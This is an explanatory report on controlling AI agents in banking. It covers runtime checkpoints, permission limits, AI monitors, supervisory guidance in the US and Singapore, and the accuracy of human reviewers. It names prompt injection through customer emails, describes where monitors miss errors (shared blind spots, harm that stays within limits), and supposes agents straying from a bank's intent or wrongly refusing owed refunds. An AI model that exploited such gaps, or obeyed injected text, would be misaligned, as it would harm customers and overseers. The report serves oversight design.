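A lender cannot find out, even by phoning, whether a declined applicant would have repaid. The invented lender from earlier could test this by approving 30 of its 3,000 automatic declines each month, chosen at random from applicants who score just above the 10% cut-off and can afford the repayments. If their default risk is 12%, the lender will lose an average of £248 on each loan (0.88 × £400 − 0.12 × £5,000), or about £7,400 a month. No alert would show that the lender had been turning away profitable customers, but it will know this if only 5% of the test loans have defaulted after many months.

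## The case for automatic limits and AI-assisted monitoring

Staff who supervise a system by its results need time to notice a problem, find the cause and step in. They may not have that time when software is moving money. Suppose the invented bank uses an AI agent to refund fees charged by mistake. On a normal day the agent makes 2,000 refunds averaging £40, or £80,000 over ten hours. One morning a fault makes it repeat the same batch at ten refunds a second. If the agent sends *r* payments a second, averaging *v* pounds, and staff take *t* seconds to stop it, the bank pays out *rvt* pounds. If staff take ten minutes, that comes to 10 × £40 × 600, or £240,000.

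A cap of £15,000 an hour, enforced by software that the agent cannot change, would stop the refunds after about 38 seconds. Supporters of automatic limits argue that systems that act in seconds need equally fast controls. People still set the limits, but in advance. The £15,000 cap is nearly twice the normal hourly total of £8,000. A cap of £9,000 would reduce the possible loss, but it would also stop the agent on busy days, such as the day after the bank overcharges thousands of customers.

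The FSB warned in its June draft that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", as quoted in The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). An agent might stray from what the firm intended before staff knew or could intervene.

### Singapore's checkpoints for agents

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper that proposes how to build such controls, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the system is working, as opposed to when the bank tests or approves it. MAS wrote the paper with financial institutions and technology firms under BuildFin.ai, its programme for developing AI responsibly.

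According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is for agents that act on their own, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. It is not aimed at assistants that only draft recommendations for staff. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes a framework that covers what an agent is authorized to do, how the bank assesses each proposed action before it happens, and which records the bank keeps.

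The bank first writes a mandate that sets out the agent's tasks and limits. Before acting, the agent sends a proposal to a "governance checkpoint", which compares it with the mandate and the bank's risk limits. An action within the limits can go ahead, while one that meets a trigger for human review waits for a person. The checkpoint records its decision before the agent acts. If the action turns out badly, staff can look up what the agent was authorized to do, what it proposed and why the checkpoint allowed it.

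A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* calls this a shift away from static oversight of models. Validation before launch can estimate how often a model will be wrong, whereas a checkpoint examines a particular payment, which may be wrong even if the model passed every test.

Banks have no duty to follow SAFR, which Baker McKenzie notes is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and does not anticipate future rules. Firms have tried it in payments and treasury operations, wealth management, compliance reviews and client advice, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). These trials suggest that firms can build the checkpoints. To learn whether the checkpoints prevent losses, firms would have to count the harmful actions the checkpoints stopped, the harmful ones they missed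 and the good ones they delayed. The firms that helped write SAFR presumably also want to use or sell agents, which gives them a reason to prefer controls that need few staff.

Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, also wants banks and wealth managers to curb agents' autonomy over clients' money. Tan (2026) reports in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* that he asked why anyone would give an agent looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. The comparison is useful because portfolio managers already work under written limits, which a bank could adapt. But a good manager would refuse an absurd trade even if the limits allowed it, and an agent might not, so the agent's limits should probably be tighter.

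Customers' own agents are a separate problem, because the bank did not choose them and cannot set their permissions. If an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank may not be able to tell it from the customer. The head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned the public in November against sharing login details with agents. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol for checking an agent's identity and authority. *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users' behalf* (Koh and Chee, 2026) reports that the Singaporean bank OCBC has already blocked outside agents such as Meta's Muse from transacting for its customers, and that other banks discourage their use.

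### Identities, permissions and limits

According to the Taiwanese news report *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026), the FSB's final guidance introduces "least agency", the idea that a bank should give each of its own agents only the permissions and access that the agent's task requires. The June draft had already applied an older security principle, "least privilege", to agents and any sub-agents.

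An agent's permissions can easily exceed its job. The DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, distinguishes an agent's capability, its access and its intended authority. The refund agent's model may be capable of writing any payment instruction, and its login may give it access to every customer's account, but the bank intends it only to return wrongly charged fees. Least agency means cutting the agent's access to match its intended authority, so that a mistake by the model can do less damage.

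The final guidance also recommends a unique identifier for every agent, so the bank's systems can distinguish agents from human users and trace what each one did. If the refund agent used a team leader's login, the records would show the team leader making 2,000 refunds a day. The bank also couldn't withdraw the agent's access without locking out the team leader.

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that the FSB's draft suggested granting, changing or revoking an agent's permissions in real time, based on its behaviour and the context. For example, the refund agent might have access to a customer's account only while working on that customer's complaint.

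The invented bank might then set these limits:

| Request | Goes ahead | Waits for a person | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one refund | Up to £500 | £500 to £5,000 | Above £5,000 |
| Total to one customer in 30 days | Up to £500 | £500 to £5,000 | Above £5,000 |
| Where the money goes | The account that paid the fee | The customer's other accounts at the bank | Any other account |
| All refunds in one hour | Up to £15,000 | – | Any further refund until staff restart the agent |
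| Customer records | Reading the complaint and fees | – | Changing or deleting anything |

The last column includes the agent's forbidden actions. The bank may still take a blocked action by another route. For example, if a customer is owed £6,000, an employee has to make the payment.

The agent should send its request to the checkpoint and have no direct access to the payment system. Only the checkpoint should be able to pass an instruction to that system. A written instruction telling the agent to stay below £500 is a much weaker control, because the model may misread or ignore it.

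Filters check the text the agent receives and the text it is about to send. Refund requests arrive in emails from strangers, and an email may contain text intended to redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection. An input filter can flag such text, but it will not recognise every case, so the bank still needs the limits on amounts and recipients. An output filter could, for example, stop a letter that included another customer's account number.

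The bank also needs complete logs. The FSB's draft recommended explanations that trace an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final output. For each refund, the log might contain the customer's email, the records the agent opened, the model version, the result of every check and the name of anyone who approved the payment. Separate software should write the log so that the agent cannot alter the evidence of its mistakes.

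Few of these controls are controversial. In its response to the FSB's consultation, JPMorgan Chase lists agent identity, least-privilege access, controls enforced at runtime, escalation for higher-risk actions, circuit breakers and human override among its own practices. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) assigns least privilege, traceable identity and auditability to the design stage. This is sensible because a bank that adds agent identities after launch cannot reconstruct which agent did what before then.

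Banks are still building the systems that would apply such controls across many agents. The Asian Banker reports that the Singaporean bank DBS has begun work on an "agent control plane" for tasks such as preparing credit memos and serving customers. JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run by themselves for hours, but its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, said longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

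### Three refunds

A customer of the invented bank writes that it charged a £35 late-payment fee twice. The agent finds both charges and proposes a £35 refund to the account that paid them. The checkpoint confirms the agent's identity, finds a matching fee that the bank has not already refunded, and adds £35 to the customer's 30-day total and the bank's hourly total. Both totals stay within their limits, so the refund goes out within seconds. No employee sees the case unless it enters a random sample.

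Another customer complains that the bank has charged interest for two years on an overdraft that should have been free. The agent proposes a refund of £1,850. Because this is above £500, the checkpoint holds the payment and sends the case to the refunds team. An employee checks the statements, finds that the agent counted one month's £80 charge twice, and approves £1,770. The approval covers only that amount and that account, so the checkpoint would still hold the payment if the agent proposed £1,850 again.

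The bank owes a third customer £420. The customer asks by email for the money to go to an account at another bank, because they plan to close their existing account. The agent proposes the payment, which is within the value limit, but the checkpoint blocks it because of the destination. The refunds team cannot approve it with a click. An employee has to phone the customer on the number already on file and confirm the new account through the bank's usual identity checks. If the customer is genuine, as they may well be, the rule delays their refund by a day or two.

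### Using a second model as a monitor

The checkpoint can compare amounts and account numbers, but it cannot judge whether a complaint deserves a refund. AI-in-the-loop monitoring gives that job to a second model, which alerts staff when something looks wrong. In its draft, the FSB accepted that people may need another AI agent to help monitor an agent's many steps, but left ultimate accountability with the institution and its people. The Asian Banker reports that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, found some of its members experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, or "AI as a judge".

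At the invented bank, the checking model receives the customer's email and the fee records and, like a second human approver, calculates the refund itself before it receives the agent's figure. If the two amounts agree, the refund goes on to the checkpoint. If they differ, the payment waits and an employee receives both calculations with links to the records. The monitor also tracks the agent's behaviour over time. An increase in the average refund from £40 to £55 in a week would trigger an alert even if every payment had passed.

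Suppose 1% of the 2,000 refunds the agent proposes each day are wrong, which is 20 refunds. The checking model flags 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. Staff then receive 16 real alerts and about 40 false alarms a day, so about 29% of alerts are real. More generally, if a share *e* of refunds are wrong, and the model flags a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the correct ones, the probability that an alert is real is *ed*/(*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

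The probability that an alert is real falls as the agent improves. If only 0.1% of refunds were wrong, staff would still get about 40 false alarms a day but fewer than two real alerts, so about 4% of alerts would be real. Employees who have dismissed 24 alerts in a row may not check the next one carefully. The bank could hold only disputed refunds above £100 and check a random sample of the smaller ones. It would miss some £40 mistakes, but staff could read the alerts properly.

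### Shared blind spots and harm within the limits

The checking model may catch fewer than 80% of the agent's mistakes if both rely on the same faulty information. Suppose that half of the agent's 20 daily mistakes come from an outdated list of fees, which makes a legitimate £12 charge look like an error. If the checking model uses the same list, it will miss all ten of those mistakes. It will still catch eight of the other ten, so 12 wrong refunds a day will go out instead of four.

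A third model would help much less than the bank might expect. If the checkers' misses were unrelated, a third model that also caught 80% would cut undetected mistakes from four a day to 0.8. If it relied on the same fee list as the other two, more than ten a day would get through. Models from one supplier may also share faults from their training. The FSB's draft warned of a similar problem on a larger scale, where reliance on a few providers and shared models could make institutions behave alike and amplify a downturn.

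Supporters of AI monitoring therefore want checks that are independent of the agent. Buying the second model from another supplier helps with faults in training, but not when both models read the same outdated document. To catch the resulting errors, the bank could use ordinary software to compare each refund with the fee table in its accounting system. This check doesn't rely on a language model, but it will fail if the accounting table is wrong too.

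Fixed limits have a different gap, because people can only write them for harms they foresee. Suppose a change to the model makes the agent refund an extra 400 fees a day that customers did owe. Each refund is small, matches a real fee and goes to the right account. The hourly total rises from £8,000 to £9,600, well below the £15,000 cap, and the bank loses £16,000 a day. If the change instead makes the agent refuse refunds that customers are due, no payment limit can catch the fault, because the agent never proposes those payments.

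Regular tests can find some of these faults. Each week, and whenever a supplier changes a model, the bank can run 100 old cases with known mistakes through the checking model and count how many it flags. The mistakes in these cases have to resemble the ones the agent makes. If they are all bad arithmetic, the checking model could keep scoring 80% while missing every refund based on the old fee list. The bank should also confirm that the limits work, for example by proposing a £501 refund in a test environment and checking that it waits for a person.

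Employees can catch some of what the tests miss by checking a random sample of refunds. An employee who spends five minutes on each refund can read 50 a day in a little over four hours. If the agent were making 400 undeserved refunds among 2,400, the sample would contain about eight of them on the first day. The 12 daily mistakes that the checking model misses are harder to find, but five daily samples would have a 78% chance of including at least one. The bank needs a second sample, of refused requests, to find out whether the agent has become too strict.

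An analyst who finds a wrongly refunded £12 charge can trace it to the outdated list. The bank can then replace the list, add the case to the weekly tests and ask the analyst to look for earlier refunds with the same fault.

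## The case for relying on existing risk-based bank rules

Banks have relied on statistical models for decades and are used to sampling, regular testing and naming owners. US supervisors and the industry's trade bodies argue that banks should therefore manage AI mostly with the routines they already have for models, suppliers and operations, and put the most effort where a failure would do the most damage. On this view, the bank decides for each use of AI whether a person should approve every decision, supervise the system or respond to its alerts.

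The invented bank might have a model that chooses which customers receive a newsletter about savings accounts. If the model fails, some customers get an irrelevant email. Giving it the same weekly meetings and sampled reviews as the fraud model would take analysts away from payments for very little benefit.

### What the older US guidance asked for

The *Guidance on Model Risk Management* was the main US text for 15 years. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

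SR 11-7 called on banks to keep checking a model after launch. Banks would use ongoing monitoring to confirm that the data still arrived correctly, the software still ran as designed, and the model still suited their customers and markets. They would use outcomes analysis to compare the model's predictions with what happened. At the invented lender, 90 defaults among 1,000 borrowers given a 6% chance of default would be very hard to attribute to bad luck. SR 11-7 also called on banks to review each model at least once a year.

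The 2011 guidance called for banks to find out why staff overrode a model and to track how those cases turned out. It treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the model's results, as evidence that the model probably needed revision.

The OCC had covered overrides in lending much earlier, in its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. On a scale where higher scores are safer, a low-side override approves an applicant who scores below the cut-off, and a high-side override declines one who meets it. The OCC wanted lenders to monitor both. It was also concerned about discrimination, because staff who waive the cut-off for some applicants but not for others in the same position can break fair-lending law even if the score treats everyone alike.

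The invented lender could use this kind of tracking to check whether its appeals staff improve on the model. It reverses about 30 declines a month on appeal, or 360 a year, all of them low-side overrides. Suppose the model gave these applicants an average default probability of 12%, which implies about 43 defaults. If only 20 default, the lender earns an average of £100 on each loan. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the standard deviation is only about six defaults. The appeals staff are probably using information that the model lacks, and the lender should find out what it is. If 43 default, the staff have done no better than the model. One month's overrides would be too few to tell, since the model predicts fewer than four defaults among 30 loans.

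### What changed in April 2026

The three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7. The OCC's bulletin accompanying the same text, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinds the 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The invented lender, if it were American, would be far below that. Even if it made 6,500 loans a month averaging £8,000, and every loan ran for three years, it would have less than £2 billion outstanding. The agencies say the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank if its widespread and complex models or its unusual business expose it to significant model risk. A lender whose software decides 90% of its applications might well qualify, but it would have to decide that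 for itself.

SR 26-2 explains more exactly how to match effort to risk. A model's *exposure* is how much it influences the bank's business decisions, which the bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Its *purpose* is what the bank uses it for, and financial risk management and regulatory compliance count as important purposes. Exposure and purpose together determine materiality. The bank then considers the model's *inherent risk*, which depends on its complexity, assumptions and data quality. For an immaterial model such as the newsletter one, the bank may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and note what would make it material.

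The passage on monitoring is shorter than it was in 2011. A bank evaluates whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. How often it does this depends on the type of model, the availability of new data and materiality, with no requirement to do it at least once a year. If performance has slipped, the bank may rebuild the model, adjust it or apply an overlay, which is a correction to the model's output for a whole group of cases. For example, a lender might add two percentage points to every applicant's default probability in a town whose main employer has closed.

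SR 26-2 covers overlays, the closest it comes to overrides, but does not address staff replacing a model's output in a single case. A bank can still track overrides, and has good reason to, but if it stops, an examiner can no longer cite model risk guidance recommending it.

The new guidance also has less force than many banks gave the old. SR 11-7 was not law either, but they treated it as if it were. The agencies now state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against legal violations, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from managing model risk badly. Supporters can fairly expect this to reduce paperwork, because an examiner has to identify a dangerous practice, not just a missing document. But examiners may also step in later. If a lender never compares its predictions with defaults, little may look unsafe until it suffers losses.

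### A lighter touch for low-risk uses

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the committee that produced the FSB's AI guidance. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, delivered at an FSB event on 7 July, Bowman (2026) said that lower-risk uses should receive "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch". She wants firms to specify how they use AI and whether each use is material to their operations or legal duties, and to set controls accordingly. She thinks practices that suit a large bank with complex systems are not appropriate for a small bank with simple ones. She was giving her own views, not the Federal Reserve's.

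A week later, in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*, Bowman (2026) added that firms should use their existing risk frameworks, with extra controls for the specific risks of each AI application. She also argued that a bank's management knows its customers and its risk appetite better than supervisors do, so supervisors should set clear expectations and not micromanage. She hopes that AI will help banks lend to people with little credit history, but she acknowledged that AI with a direct effect on credit decisions raises harder legal compliance problems than other uses. Her lighter approach to supervision would therefore suit a tool that searches the bank's own manuals much better than it would suit the invented lender's scoring model.

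The industry takes a similar position. The Global Financial Markets Association (2026) represents large financial firms through trade associations in Europe, Asia and North America. Its response to the FSB's June draft asked the FSB to make clear that firms can rely on existing frameworks that achieve the intended results, without "parallel AI-specific governance structures". It also opposed any wording that might require human oversight of every use. For internal productivity tools, it suggested that automated controls, alerts, independent tests and comparisons with other models might work better than manual reviews that add nothing. Where people do review, it wants supervisors to consider whether the review is effective, not merely whether it exists.

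The GFMA also reasonably objects to the assumption that a process becomes riskier when AI takes it over. If employees used to get 3% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, customers are better off on an ordinary day. But the agent could send ten wrong refunds a second, which the employees never could, so a bank comparing the two should look at errors in the worst hour as well as the average error rate.

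All of this depends on the bank judging materiality correctly. The GFMA argues that firms are best placed to develop their own methods, based on a system's scale, purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers or markets. Firms know their systems best, but they also save money when they put a system in a lower category. The head of refunds at the invented bank could argue that an agent making £40 payments is minor, even though it has access to customers' accounts.

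The association would also let business lines test and monitor lower-risk uses without the independent risk function. That is sensible for the newsletter model, but if a system is in the wrong category, it could exclude the people most likely to notice the mistake. A bank could avoid this by having the risk function confirm every system's category and leaving routine monitoring of low-risk systems to the business lines. The confirmation might take an hour or two per system and would be repeated whenever the system gets new permissions.

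### The gap for generative AI and agents

The main criticism of the US approach is that a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". At the invented bank, the guidance covers the fraud model that staff have run for years but not the refund agent, which could pay out £240,000 by mistake in ten minutes.

SR 26-2 can cover one part of a loan decision and not another. Suppose a large language model reads an applicant's payslips and passes the income figure to a conventional scoring model. SR 26-2 applies to the scoring model but not to the language model. A careful validator would still check the income figures, since the quality of a model's inputs is part of its inherent risk, but would have no guidance on how to test the language model that produced them.

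The agencies reply in the same footnote that a bank's wider risk management and governance should determine the controls for any system outside the guidance. Lending laws also apply whatever software the bank uses, so a US lender still has to give a rejected applicant its reasons and still may not discriminate. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks have to face the risks of these systems even if regulators find definitive guidance impractical. Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

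Existing rules already give banks duties, but a bank also needs to know how to meet them. Some of the older methods transfer easily. A bank can list an AI agent in its model inventory, assign it an owner, and have it challenged by someone with enough independence and standing to get it changed, which the agencies call "effective challenge". Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's estimates with actual results, is harder. A chatbot's answer about early repayment contains no estimate to compare, so the bank has to define what counts as an error, have staff grade a sample of answers, and check that two graders agree.

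The GFMA concedes that some traditional practices may not work for AI. Most of the large language models that financial firms use come from a few suppliers, which do not share their training data, test methods or validation data. The association therefore wants supervisors to accept other forms of testing. It also considers approval before launch insufficient for agents, because their effective capabilities may change afterwards, and asks for continuous monitoring while they run. Although the GFMA mostly wants fewer new rules, this request brings the industry close to the supporters of automatic limits.

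Bowman has also raised doubts. In a speech on 1 May, she said that banks were relying on existing frameworks for AI but that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future", the ABA Banking Journal reports. In April the agencies had promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The request would seek comments from banks and the public, so it would not fill the gap by itself. Banks that want to comment can check the Federal Register for the request and its deadline.

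The OCC has since partly filled the gap for its own examiners with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that introduces a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. The term "super intelligence" follows a recent executive order and covers the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, because SR 26-2's principles already cover other models (OCC, 2026). Its 16 components include human controls, performance monitoring, testing and resilience.

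The framework ranks systems by the possible consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given them, and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. SR 26-2 would exclude the drafting model because it is generative, and the simple agent because it is an agent and perhaps also because it follows fixed rules. Here the examiners' framework is the better guide to what could go wrong.

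However, the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI, and the framework creates no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A prudent bank will presumably read it anyway, since it describes what an examiner may ask about. The framework does not direct the examiners of banks whose main supervisor is the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

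### Singapore's broader guidelines

Singapore's regulator, MAS, also wants banks to match controls to risk, but it includes the newest systems. Its final *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, issued on 7 October 2026, apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. A bank in Singapore therefore doesn't have to decide whether its payslip reader counts as generative to know that the guidelines apply.

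MAS expects firms to oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage them throughout a system's life, manage risks from other companies' AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The board and senior management have to set policies, procedures and a clear risk appetite, meaning how much risk the firm will accept (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, 2026). The OCC, by contrast, tells examiners that banks need no separate risk appetite for AI. The invented bank's board could satisfy the OCC with a general limit on operational losses, but in Singapore it would probably have to explain how that limit applies to the refund agent.

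Under the guidelines, firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability by 7 October 2028. A bank can reasonably set up its inventory and assign responsibility before it builds detailed controls. But the controls that would catch a faulty agent in use are not due until 2028, so a bank that waited until then could run agents for two years without them.

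MAS guidelines are not law, and breaching them brings no fine. But MAS may consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. A Singaporean bank that ignored them could therefore be judged riskier by its supervisor, which is a risk an American bank does not face under SR 26-2.

Broad coverage has not settled how to control agents either. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. By then, firms that have tried MAS's voluntary checkpoints should have some results to share.

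## Whether human reviewers catch the model's errors

Supervisors in the US and Singapore let banks largely decide where a person should review an AI system's output. To decide well, a bank needs to know how accurate its reviewers are. The invented lender gains from an underwriter's review of a 6% applicant only if the underwriter sorts about four in five of these applicants correctly. Experience in the job does not guarantee that accuracy.

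Reviewers with automation bias trust the model too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on earlier research to separate errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. An underwriter makes the first kind of error by declining a sound applicant because of a wrong score, and the second by overlooking an altered payslip because no alert appeared. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgement. A bank has to find out which problem it has, because fixing one can make the other worse.

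### Lenders who improved on a model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested human discretion on real credit decisions at 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. In late November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the companies an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit based on what they knew about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation.

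The companies with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, as the researchers had hoped. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's.

Almost all of this gain came from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Among customers that many lenders were competing for, the companies with the slider had worse payment results than the control group. They may have accepted that risk knowingly, because their total orders grew by 68% more.

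A supplier that deals with a customer every week knows things an underwriter reading a stranger's file does not. The companies could also choose which limits to change, whereas the invented lender's software selects the applicants its underwriters see. Two months is too short to learn much about serious defaults, and most of the late payments were probably only days or weeks overdue. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

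Other studies support the idea that people help when they have extra information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied loan officers at a technology company that lends to small businesses, who made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used "soft" information, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. In medicine, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

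In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a field experiment at a lender, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) found that microloan evaluators improved, and showed less gender bias, when they received both more information about applicants and explanations of the machine's advice.

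### Bankers who did worse than the advice

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car loans that compared software with human underwriters. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse as loans became riskier and more complex. This is a problem for the invented lender, whose score band sends its underwriters the riskier applicants. However, the underwriters in the experiment were competing with the software, and people reviewing its recommendations might do better.

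The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people who received AI recommendations. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. The borrowers were members of the public who had earlier played a game in which each received a loan of 100 points, which tripled to 300, and chose how much to return. The bankers saw 12 pairs of these borrowers, with details such as age, income and education, and chose one from each pair. The researchers paid each banker according to how much a borrower they had chosen had returned.

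A third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "fair" model that left them out. The bankers' average results were:

| Advice | Points returned by the borrowers they chose | Points if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – |
| Generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |
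| Fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that bankers without AI did no better than chance, and that AI advice did not help them. Across both professions in the study, people followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, which the researchers interpret as algorithm aversion.

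Participants still gave some weight to the generic model's discriminatory advice, which favoured men and Germans. They followed it as readily as the fair model's advice, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and their choices shifted against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias, but German participants continued to favour German applicants. So even if a bank removes nationality from its model, its staff could reintroduce nationality bias through overrides.

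The game was a harsh test of the bankers, since they could not phone anyone or ask for a payslip. The researchers also did not test their models on a new set of borrowers, so the table may overstate the advantage of following the advice. How much participants said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they had followed it, which should worry any bank that uses staff surveys to measure reliance on AI.

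### Automation bias in recent experiments

The bankers in the Commission's experiment trusted the AI too little, but many other studies have found that people trust AI too much. Of the studies that the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks similar to their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Bank staff may therefore do better than the typical experimental subject if they have a reason to review properly.

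*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. In the easy cases where the AI was wrong, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's. Beliefs about AI had no detectable effect. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. People with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions, as did people for whom making a correction took extra effort.

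In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, then made 560 assessments with AI support. In 67 of these, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold. The switches replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times and corrected a mistake 29 times, so they did more harm than good, though the 38 new errors made up only 7% of all assessments.

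With language models, staff review fluent text instead of a score, and the text can influence what they think. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their text and their own opinions moved towards the views it suggested. An employee who edits an optimistic AI-drafted credit paper could similarly become more optimistic about the borrower. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least.

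A bank cannot assume that a language model would be a more sceptical reviewer than a person. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too heavily on reports from another tool.

### The 711 warnings at Citigroup

In one of the best-documented failures of review at a bank, a trader in London made a typing mistake, and conventional software, not AI, processed it. The case is relevant to AI because the trader was doing what banks ask reviewers to do, which is to check a screen that software has prepared and then approve or cancel.

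On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index, instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 orders.

The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the software used −1 in place of the missing index price. As a result, the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

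At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed them without reading the whole list. Some warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and these stopped $248 billion of the sale. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override all at once. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Selling began within a minute of the first warning.

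Later controls suspended most of the orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed a strange figure in another system and cancelled the sale at 09:10. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

A hard block on the total value would have stopped the whole sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had only a soft limit of $100 million, which triggered only a warning. Because of the missing data, the warning did not show the value of the sale.

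The staff watching live orders did not catch the mistake either. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it failed to escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team did not receive most of its alerts because its software filtered them out, and it emailed colleagues 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), traders could click through the warnings "with ease", and the PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

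An employee who approves an AI agent's payments could face the same combination of a long list of minor warnings, a check figure that depends on a broken feed, and an approval button that is quicker to click than the warnings are to read. A hard limit is the better control for a sale more than 7,000 times too large, because rejecting it takes no judgement. The bank can then save warnings for cases that need thought, and show few enough for a person to read them all.

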